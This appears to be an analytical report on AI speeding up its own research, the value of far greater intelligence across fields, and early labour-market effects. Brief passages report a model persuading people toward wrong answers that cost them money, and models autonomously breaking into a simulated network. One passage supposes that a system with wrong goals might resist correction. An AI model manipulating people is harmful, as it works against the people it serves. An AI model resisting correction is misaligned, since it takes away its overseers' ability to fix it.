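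Doubling the pace of research would be fairly modest in the AI 2027 scenario, where the superhuman coder alone speeds up research fivefold. It would still be far more than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow, external limits would suggest inside the laboratory. But we can't use it to determine the value of r, since research that is only partly automated would speed up in either case.

### Estimates of r

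In principle, we can estimate r from history by comparing how much software has improved with how much research the improvement took. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about 9.5 doublings in efficiency. But research effort is hard to measure. If the relevant effort is the number of researchers, and that number doubled every year, effort doubled 7 times and r is about 1.35. If it is computing power for experiments, and this grew fourfold a year like the largest training runs, effort doubled 14 times and r is about 0.7. Both growth rates are assumptions for illustration, but they show that the same software progress can imply an r above or below 1.

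Published estimates of r therefore span a wide range. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in a 2025 analysis of how fast and how large a software explosion might be. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, where β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months, an r of 0.4 would make each doubling take about 50% longer than the last. With an r of 3.6, each doubling would take about a sixth as long as the last, and software would reach whatever limit it has within four months. The AI 2027 forecasters' guesses about research taste implied an r of about 4, above this range.

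Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff, without assuming that AI does all the research. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the ECI to make AI research about 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That would make the loop about 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be, equivalent to an r of 0.6 for research as companies now do it. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the return has been rising. Engineers probably overstate how much AI helps them, however, so the true figure could be lower.

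Their calculation leaves out research taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimated what their own results would add. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in ECI since December 2025. If taste in real AI research improved at this rate and AI ran the whole laboratory, the loop would sustain itself across most of Cunningham and colleagues' plausible range for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range. In that case, it would not sustain itself at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

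In the AI Futures Project's model, better taste alone makes successive doublings faster in 51% of simulations with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, and in 88% with the rate from TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because both assume that a trend from small tasks on one chip also holds for the largest training runs, and that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments. The results above give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

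### Whether chips for experiments set the pace

Adding more AI researchers helps little if they all have to wait for the same chips. Economists ask how far one input can replace another, and the inputs to AI research are thinking and computing power. If they are good substitutes, a company with a fixed number of chips can keep speeding up its research with more and better thinking. If they are complements, like drivers and lorries, extra thinking soon stops helping.

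In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether thinking can substitute for computing in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline analysis, the two were substitutes. They were complements when the analysis accounted for the growing size of leading AI models. This adjustment matters because a company may need experiments nearly as large as its next model to learn anything useful about it. Data from four companies, two of them founded late in the period, are too limited to show which analysis is right.

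The two versions differ in how better algorithms affect experiments. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company repeat last year's experiment on half the chips. If small experiments are informative enough, the company can run ever more of them, and chips never become a hard limit. But suppose an informative experiment needs 1% of the chips that the company uses to train its largest model. Then at most a hundred can run at once on those chips, however efficient the algorithms become, because the largest model grows as the algorithms improve. Researchers learn a great deal from small experiments, though some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. The truth is probably between the two versions, and a limit on chips would constrain research more as it sped up.

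Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. In one variant of TasteVal, the model had to think at length between experiments instead of sitting idle. This made it about 1.4 times as efficient with chips for 53% more total cost, although the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. In the extreme case, an AI could predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their earlier runs. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score will stay the same and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until around October 2030, which is much slower than their progress in designing experiments.

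*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. This is some evidence against an early limit from chips, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's supply of chips is also growing, whereas the fast loop has to work with a roughly fixed supply. Code review has meanwhile become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so the company has automated part of the review.

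### Data, cost and the limits of judgement

Genewein and colleagues discuss several other things that could slow AI's progress beyond human level, including the possibility that companies run out of good training data. Companies could instead use records of AI systems practising in simulations or acting in the world, which Genewein and colleagues think might work fairly smoothly. This approach works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. Data about which research directions succeed will accumulate much more slowly.

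More capable models might also need much more computing to run. On a fixed supply of chips, a model that needs four times as much computing as its predecessor cancels out two doublings of efficiency, leaving the company with as many AI researchers as before. That can still be worthwhile if the new ones are much better. But if each step up in ability needs several times as much computing, as it would if research kept getting harder in the way Thorstad describes, much of the gain from better software would go toward running the same number of AI researchers.

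TasteVal gives some support to the worry that AI might be unable to form new concepts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' submissions didn't either. Most were new combinations of known methods, as most AI progress has been so far. This suggests that AI research can go a long way without invention. It doesn't show what happens when the useful combinations run out, which would appear as a fall in r.

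An AI that improves itself also has to recognise work better than its own. This is easy when the work is a faster program, because anyone can time it. Research plans and explanations can't be measured so simply, and a model that prefers its own style would train its successor to share its faults. Epoch found signs of this in November, when models preferred their own output to better work by people. In TasteVal, the best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A model can learn to check for chance variation fairly easily, but a preference for its own work is harder to train away if the same model does the grading.

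### What would show that r is above or below 1

The clearest evidence for an r above 1 would come from a company whose algorithms became more efficient while its research chips and staff stayed about the same. If efficiency doubled three or four times in a row after AI was already doing nearly all the research, and each doubling took less time than the last, one-off gains from automation could no longer explain the acceleration. Such a clear case is unlikely because companies are buying chips so quickly, but they could publish enough data to estimate r. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast each company's algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of its technical advances AI produces.

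An r above 1 would be considerably more likely if final scores on TasteVal started doubling much faster than every 14.6 months, preferably on tasks that give the AI no score to aim at. That would show AI achieving better results than people, rather than reaching the same results sooner.

If the pace of progress levelled off at two or three times the old rate while AI took over the remaining research and the models kept improving, that would be evidence that r is below 1. It would also be evidence if a company with unlimited AI researchers moved half its chips from experiments to serving customers and its progress slowed by nearly half. A levelling-off before AI can choose research problems well would be much weaker evidence, because people would still be doing part of the research, and r describes what happens once AI does all of it.

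## What far greater intelligence could do that more workers could not

Even if AI speeds up its own development, the resulting gains in intelligence could matter less than their size suggests. A system that thinks a million times better than people would have an enormous advantage in tasks that need only thought, but almost none while waiting for cells to grow in a dish. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability is not power depends on such delays being common.

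In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with any given task, and how soon. The term adapts the economic concept of marginal returns to labour, the extra output that one more worker brings. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei lists five things that can hold a task back when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

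Most of these limits weaken over time. Kelly's brilliant physicist still needs a particle collider, but might help to build a bigger one sooner. Greater intelligence can therefore add little to a task over one year but a lot to the same task over twenty.

Amodei imagines a million copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as many hours of thinking as 10 to 100 million people. If one person in a thousand does research, the world has about eight million researchers, so the AIs would do more thinking than all of them combined, and with far more talent. Amodei guesses that biology would advance at least ten times as fast, which is a modest speedup for so much added talent. But these AIs would be only somewhat better than the best people, so we can infer little from his guess about systems far beyond them.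 Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks the other limits would reduce the effect.

### Problems that need only thought

If intelligence has high returns in any field, it should have them in mathematics, because mathematicians don't need laboratories, patients or planning permission. The results of 2026 suggest that the returns there are high.

One of them concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^3 multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Volker Strassen cut the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and how decades of work brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has n^2 entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On 2 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated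 proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Human mathematicians soon found other proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

The November proof works by contradiction, and no step had to wait for an experiment. It shows that anyone with a faster method could use it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network became smaller than another theorem allows.

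On the same day, OpenAI settled what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Both concern linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops, when all the costs and limits are simple sums. OpenAI's new algorithm, unlike earlier ones with guaranteed speed, doesn't need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits.

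The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The simplex method solves these problems by walking along the edges of a many-dimensional shape from corner to corner, and the conjecture held that a reasonably short path always exists. OpenAI's AI found a family of shapes for which it doesn't.

Two of the year's results allow a rough comparison between AI and large groups of people. Gil Kalai ran two polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a problem together in public and anyone can join. The first, in 2010, tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The second, in 2015 and 2016, tackled the sunflower conjecture, about how large a collection of sets must be before some of them overlap in exactly the same elements. Opening the problems to everyone was not enough to solve either one. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*,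 reports that OpenAI resolved both on 24 November. The comparison is not quite fair, because the volunteers had other jobs and the AI could read about a breakthrough that people made on sunflowers in 2019.

A result about colouring the plane is better evidence that the quality of thought matters. The problem is to find the fewest colours you need so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey proved that four are too few by finding a network of 1,581 points that nobody can colour with four. OpenAI's AI has now proved that five are too few. It showed that any colouring with five colours would imply another, better-behaved colouring, which can't exist. Mathematicians had studied similar colourings before, but nobody had used them to reach a conclusion about all colourings. The AI didn't search for a bigger network, as Gasarch (2026) had assumed in *Conjectures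 that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. More workers could have helped with such a search.

This counts against the strongest form of a worry that Genewein and colleagues discuss, that AI can only recombine human concepts. It doesn't refute every form, because the new notion closely resembles an old one. To distinguish the effect of better thinking from that of more thinking, someone would have to give a large team of weaker models the same problems and the same amount of computing.

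These advances have so far changed very little outside mathematics. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would cut the work by a factor of about five if the methods had no overheads. They do have overheads, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. Huiberts, relying on an AI's reading of the Hirsch proof, says the number of dimensions of its smallest shape is a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. Real simplex programs also slightly alter the numbers in a problem, and Huiberts and co-workers had already proved that a version of this keeps the method fast. Greater intelligence may therefore help a great deal in proving theorems without helping as much in the subjects the theorems are about.

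### A network with no planted way in

Breaking into a computer network is also mostly thinking, and success has practical consequences. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike in earlier tests, it left no weak path for the AI to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

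Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour. The jump from failing every run to succeeding in every run is more informative than the cost. If the older model had succeeded in one run out of a hundred, a company could have run it a few hundred times and probably got in, so more runs would have made up for lower ability. More runs don't help if a model can never succeed, although a modest number of failures can't rule out a small chance of success. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its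 earlier tests.

The attackers had some advantages they would not have against a real company. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware showed clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was lower on "Medium" challenges, at 30%, so the labels don't rank difficulty for an AI very well.

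Even so, greater intelligence probably helps a lot in security, because an attacker needs only one mistake that the defender missed. A defender with equally good AI could look for the same mistakes first, so the gap between the two sides matters most, and even a small lead can decide the outcome.

### Drugs that have to be tested on people

Doctors have to test a drug on people before regulators approve it, and faster thinking does little to speed up those tests. Amodei notes that experiments on people often take years, and that studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. Even if an AI designed a drug for lung scarring in one second, testing it would still take years, because doctors can't tell whether a drug slows a disease until the disease has had time to get worse.

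Amodei argues that greater intelligence could shorten even clinical trials. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and it takes many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. The argument is reasonable for infections, which strike thousands of people within weeks, but weaker for lung scarring and weaker still for ageing, which takes decades. Amodei hopes for a biological measure that would show early whether an ageing treatment was working, but researchers would first have to check that the measure predicts how long people live.

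Amodei is open to the idea that AI could produce a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could produce a hundred years' worth in one. These views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay, even though a thousand years in ten averages a hundred per year. A farmer who plants a hundred fields instead of one gets a hundred times the harvest, but still has to wait until autumn. Similarly, many copies of an AI could run many experiments at once, if they had the laboratories, but they would have to wait for the results, which would then arrive together.

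Laboratories and willing patients are scarce, so a billion more competent workers would mostly lengthen the queue for them. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval. A system that could tell in advance which drugs would succeed would get about ten times as many approved from the same number of trials. More workers who choose no better than today's could not do this.

Some evidence suggests that choosing what to research is a skill. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and notes that the same few researchers often make several of them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*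 adds that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers, although human brains differ only modestly in size. Fame and funding surely explain part of this, because successful researchers attract both. But slow experiments are unlikely to explain the CRISPR delay, and a better thinker might well have avoided most of it.

### Forecasts and the part that is chance

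In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If meteorologists start with measurements that are twice as precise, they gain one doubling, so the forecast stays useful for two days longer. In general,

extra days = 2 × log2(improvement in precision)

A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At two days per doubling, it would extend useful forecasts by about 40 days, from ten days to fifty. Another millionfold improvement would add 40 more.

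In real weather, added precision would extend forecasts by less, since errors in small gusts and clouds double much faster than errors in large storms. The precision also has to come from instruments, because no system, however intelligent, can deduce the temperature over an empty stretch of ocean to six more decimal places from a few buoy readings.

Chance also limits how well anyone can forecast human affairs. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster can improve on the second score by only 0.01, because the remaining 0.21 comes from chance.

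Language models still forecast less accurately than the best humans, and catching up would not show how much further forecasts could improve. If most of the remaining error is due to chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, there is little room for improvement. But how much is due to chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who reads the newspapers might be 70% sure who will win an election, while someone who could talk to every voter might be 95% sure. A billion competent interviewers could talk to every voter as well as a superintelligence could, so much of the possible improvement may come from more workers rather than greater intelligence.

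A system that can't predict the future may still be able to steer it. Nobody can forecast each gust that an airliner will meet, but the autopilot holds its course by correcting small errors before they grow. Chaos would therefore limit a superintelligence much less where it could keep making corrections than where it had to act once and then wait.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is one way to steer events, and AI is already better at it than many people. People in the GPT-4 debates lost nothing by changing their minds, but in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success, but the model was still more persuasive, both when it argued for right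 answers and when it argued for wrong ones. The people it steered toward wrong answers earned less money.

This is some evidence that AI can talk people into acting against their interests, but the sums were small, and the model's rivals were not professional negotiators or con artists. The experiment doesn't show how AI compares with the most persuasive humans, or how much more persuasive than them anything could be. Persuasion may have a low limit, because people can stop listening, ask a friend or sleep on a decision. If so, the number of persuaders would matter more than their intelligence. A billion competent persuaders could give one person in eight an attentive companion all day, which no advertiser or government has ever been able to afford.

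### How close chess is to its ceiling

Chess shows how a task can limit what greater intelligence achieves. The best programs are rated some 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. The scales for people and programs don't match exactly, but under Elo's formula a player rated 700 points lower can expect to score less than 2% against the stronger one. When the best programs play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers start them from lopsided positions so that some games have a winner. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. If so, even a program a million times more capable than today's best could hardly ever beat them from the normal start.

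Strong chess programs draw with each other so often that more intelligence has almost no further value in those games. They can still beat humans, because the point at which more skill stops helping is well above human level, and a machine doesn't need to go beyond it to win. Draws between equals in chess are also weak evidence about business or war, where players can hide their moves, find allies and change the rules.

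### What physics and logic forbid

The laws of physics limit any intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues list several that apply to AI. Light speed limits how fast the parts of a system can exchange signals. But light crosses a 300-metre data centre in a millionth of a second, while a fast nerve signal takes over a thousandth of a second to cross a human head. A computer the size of that data centre could therefore coordinate its parts about a thousand times faster than a brain can.

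Erasing information also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts to perform 10^15 operations a second, so each operation uses 7 × 10^-13 joules. At the minimum, that much energy could erase more than 200 million bits, yet an operation handles only a few dozen. Engineers may never get close to the minimum, but physical law allows energy efficiency to improve by several more orders of magnitude.

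Hard computational problems can be a tighter limit. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a million times more computing power handles only about 20 more choices. Trying every 256-bit encryption key would remain hopeless even for a superintelligence, but an attacker who can't guess a key may be able to steal it from a badly configured computer. The limits that computer scientists describe also mostly concern worst cases or exact answers. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through any set of cities, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a circuit board, and delivery firms are content with routes that are nearly as short as possible.

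Logic imposes limits too. No method can always tell whether a program will stop, and no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic settles every question about arithmetic. These theorems apply equally to people, who have built a great deal despite them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from such limits whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the climate of 1800. A limit rules out something useful only when it applies to that exact task. OpenAI's matrix theorem is a rare example. AI chips spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and the theorem means that no superintelligence will ever find a general method for doing so with an exponent below 2.25.

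### Where a billion workers would fall short

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. They lost, despite having four months and advice from several strong young players. Voters can only choose a move that somebody has thought of, and they will choose the best one only if enough of them recognise it.

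A billion competent workers could do nearly all the work that people are now paid to do on a computer. A superintelligence's advantage over them would depend on the task. It would add little to much of this work, since a tax return, for example, is either right or wrong.

| Task | A billion competent workers | A system far beyond any person |
|---|---|---|
| Fix bugs in a million unrelated programs | Excellent | Little better |
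| Prove a theorem that needs a new idea | Stuck if nobody has the idea | Possibly far better |
| Choose which few drugs to test | Little better than today's experts | Possibly several times as many successes |
| See whether a drug works over three years | Three years | Three years, unless it finds an earlier sign |
| Predict a fair coin toss | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| Outwit a capable opponent | Depends on the best plan they can recognise | Could win nearly every time |

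A superintelligence's advantage over more workers would therefore be clearest in problems that need a single missing idea, in choosing which experiments to run when there are too few opportunities or too little time to try them all, and in contests against able opponents. The entries for drugs are the least certain, because predicting which drugs will work may require facts about the human body that nobody has measured yet. If so, the superintelligence would have to run many of the same experiments as the workers before it could do much better.

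## How its arrival would differ from the gradual replacement of workers

The arrival of superintelligence would differ most from the replacement of workers if it happened fast, and the table compares the two on that assumption. If superintelligence instead built up slowly from many copies of ordinary systems, the two transitions would share most of their early signs.

| | Worker replacement | Fast arrival of ASI |
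|---|---|---|
| Where it happens first | Millions of employers | A few companies' data centres |
| Early signals | Hiring, wages, labour's share of income | The pace of AI research, much of it secret |
| Speed | Years to decades | Months to a few years |
| Who decides | Employers, customers, regulators and courts | A few executives and officials |
| Workers' bargaining power | Shrinks one occupation at a time | Survives at first, but counts for little with the AI's owners |
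| Can people reverse it? | Yes, while enough of them still have the skills | Perhaps not |

### Payrolls and data centres

Governments publish job counts every month, but nobody publishes a similar measure of AI research. Even when METR assessed Anthropic's progress, the company kept most of the key evidence secret. Outsiders can see some signs, such as activity on GitHub, where programmers store much of the world's software. GitHub recorded about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, about fourteen times the 2025 rate. American layoffs stayed near record lows that year. Commits are a poor measure of useful work, but the contrast shows how much machines can start doing before employment changes.

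Replacement is slow even on fairly bold projections. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Even the top of that range is only about one in ten American workers.

Replacing workers is slow even when there are enough chips to run the AI agents, because employers have to find work that the agents can do reliably and then reorganise around them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. If they worked day and night, 33 million agents would put in as many hours as about 140 million people working 40-hour weeks.

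Thousands of separate employers decide whether to replace workers with AI, so one firm can learn from another's mistakes. If ASI arrived quickly, a few people would make the main decisions and have little time to make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. AI advisers could help people think faster, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the advice.

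Workers can bargain because their employer loses something when they leave. Gradual replacement by AI erodes this power in one occupation after another. If ASI arrived quickly, nurses and builders could keep their bargaining power with hospitals and building firms for years, but they would have little power over the company that owned the AI. That company's own researchers would lose their influence first. OpenAI's employees helped bring back Sam Altman by threatening to leave, but a company whose AI did all its research could ignore such a threat.

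A firm that regrets replacing its clerks with AI can hire clerks again. Rehiring gets harder over time, because a profession that stops training beginners eventually runs out of experts. With superintelligence, the chance to undo the change could disappear much sooner. A system with the wrong goals might resist correction, and even an obedient one would be hard to give up if a rival had something similar.

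### Where replacement stood at the end of 2026

American figures for 2026 show slow hiring in office work and very few layoffs. The best-known estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. They extended the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment and got 33.4 million jobs, while the real number was about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). About 700,000 of the missing 1.5 million jobs existed in April 2023 and have since gone. The trend would have added the rest. Other employment grew by 4.4 million over the same period.

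The estimate depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, there would be no gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. White-collar employment also began to fall a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, before many firms could have automated much with it, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline, though it may well have prolonged it.

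Entry-level hiring is somewhat better evidence because it can be compared across industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports that graduates who studied the affected subjects are taking jobs in shops and restaurants. Firms using AI for the simple tasks they used to give to juniors would produce this pattern, but the same industries also hired unusually fast in 2021.

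However, job openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026, to their highest rate since May 2024. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and insurance added 162,000 openings and professional and business services added 108,000. These fields seem to be among the most exposed to AI. But openings do not always lead to hires, and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

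In November, the US economy lost 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell, to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. A shrinking labour force can hide replacement by AI if you look only at the unemployment rate, or be mistaken for it if you look only at the number of jobs.

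About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Labour's share of income has also fallen, with pay and benefits making up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that the year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Labour's share can fall without AI doing people's jobs, because large profits for chipmakers and their shareholders reduce it even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

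AI has probably begun to replace workers in some office careers, mostly in junior jobs, but the effect is still so small that economists dispute whether it exists.

### Which comes first

People who expect a fast feedback loop think AI will take over AI research well before it takes over most other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They agree that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work. But they expect several disruptive waves of job losses first. Everyone would notice these losses, and public opinion about AI would change long before any explosion in technology.

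They calculate that research and development (R&D) accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Investment in machines and buildings accounts for about half, and better management and learning on the job explain much of the rest. American employers also spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that an AI company that wants revenue should build systems that do ordinary office work.

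This is a good argument about where most of the money will come from, but a much weaker one about the order of events. A company can sell office software to customers and use the same model to automate its own research. Erdil and Barnett point out that the benefits of research mostly go to other firms, which weakens the incentive to pay for it. But an AI company that finds a better algorithm can keep it secret and use it the same day.

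Their other argument is about skills. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only 6 could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will already have taken many jobs that are more routine. That is convincing for medicine, but AI research doesn't require this kind of physical work. It does require long-term planning and the ability to operate a computer for weeks without supervision, and an AI with those abilities could probably do a good deal of accountancy as well.

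AI may become able to do AI research and much other office work at about the same time, and which it automates first would depend on who adopts it first. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives reasons to expect AI companies to be first. They understand AI research better than any other job and have records of their own staff doing it. The researchers are expensive, so replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive. Few laws require a human to do the work. Failures also matter less in research, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon can't make up for a fatal mistake by operating brilliantly the next day.

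Governments could put research first to gain power over other countries. According to the same reply, even if automating ordinary jobs makes a country richer, automating research into chips, hacking and weapons would add more to its power.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating research would speed up AI progress much if the stock of chips stayed fixed. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which means that more of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. If the same were true of thinking and computing in AI research, and each made up half the cost, unlimited thinking would raise research output only about fivefold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI. In 2025 they also pointed out that automating much of the programming in research had brought only marginal gains. That claim has since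 become harder to defend, because METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

The evidence from 2026 favours the research-first order, though not decisively. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code and solved famous problems in mathematics that year, while only about 1% of American employees lost their jobs in a typical month, a normal rate in good times. But no company had automated all of its research, so the waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expect could still come first. They would be right if millions of office workers lost their jobs while people were still choosing what AI companies should research, and wrong if a company ran for a year without human researchers while white-collar employment stayed within a few per cent of its present level.

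### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Economists often expect far less from AI than the people who build it do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this largely to "weak links", the tasks that hold everything else back. For example, a restaurant with a thousand robot cooks and one waiter can't serve many more dinners than one with ten cooks and one waiter.

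In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the whole economy on this idea. Its most important number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential, and at 0, extra cooking is worthless without extra serving. At 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited.

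At an elasticity of 0.5 the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that AI can do tasks that account for 95% of costs and people do the other 5%. Set the output of each group of tasks at 1 to begin with. Then

total output = 1 ÷ (0.95/AI's output + 0.05/people's output)

Total output also starts at 1. If AI's output in its 95% of the economy becomes infinite while people's output stays the same, the first fraction falls to zero, and total output rises to 1 ÷ 0.05, or only 20 times its starting level.

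Most of that gain comes early. Total output reaches 19.6 when AI does a thousand times as much as before, and 19.9996 when it does a million times as much. Total output would therefore be only about 2% higher with an AI a million times better at these tasks than with one a thousand times better, unless the more capable AI also helped with the remaining 5%.

The 20-fold figure assumes that the same number of people keep doing the human tasks. If everyone AI displaced could move into those tasks, twenty times as many people would be nursing and rewiring old houses, and total output would rise another 20-fold. The table also includes the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

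| Who does the last 5% | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same people as before | 3.6 times the output | 20 times |
| Those people and everyone AI displaced | 72 times | 400 times |
| AI | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Once AI does everything, people no longer limit output. Machines can build more machines, and output can keep growing for as long as there are materials and energy. In this model, the big change comes when the last few tasks are automated. That requires AI and robots that are as good as people at everything, including physical work, but not better. A superintelligence could bring the change forward by working out how to automate the remaining tasks, but one that only proved theorems would not raise the cap on output.

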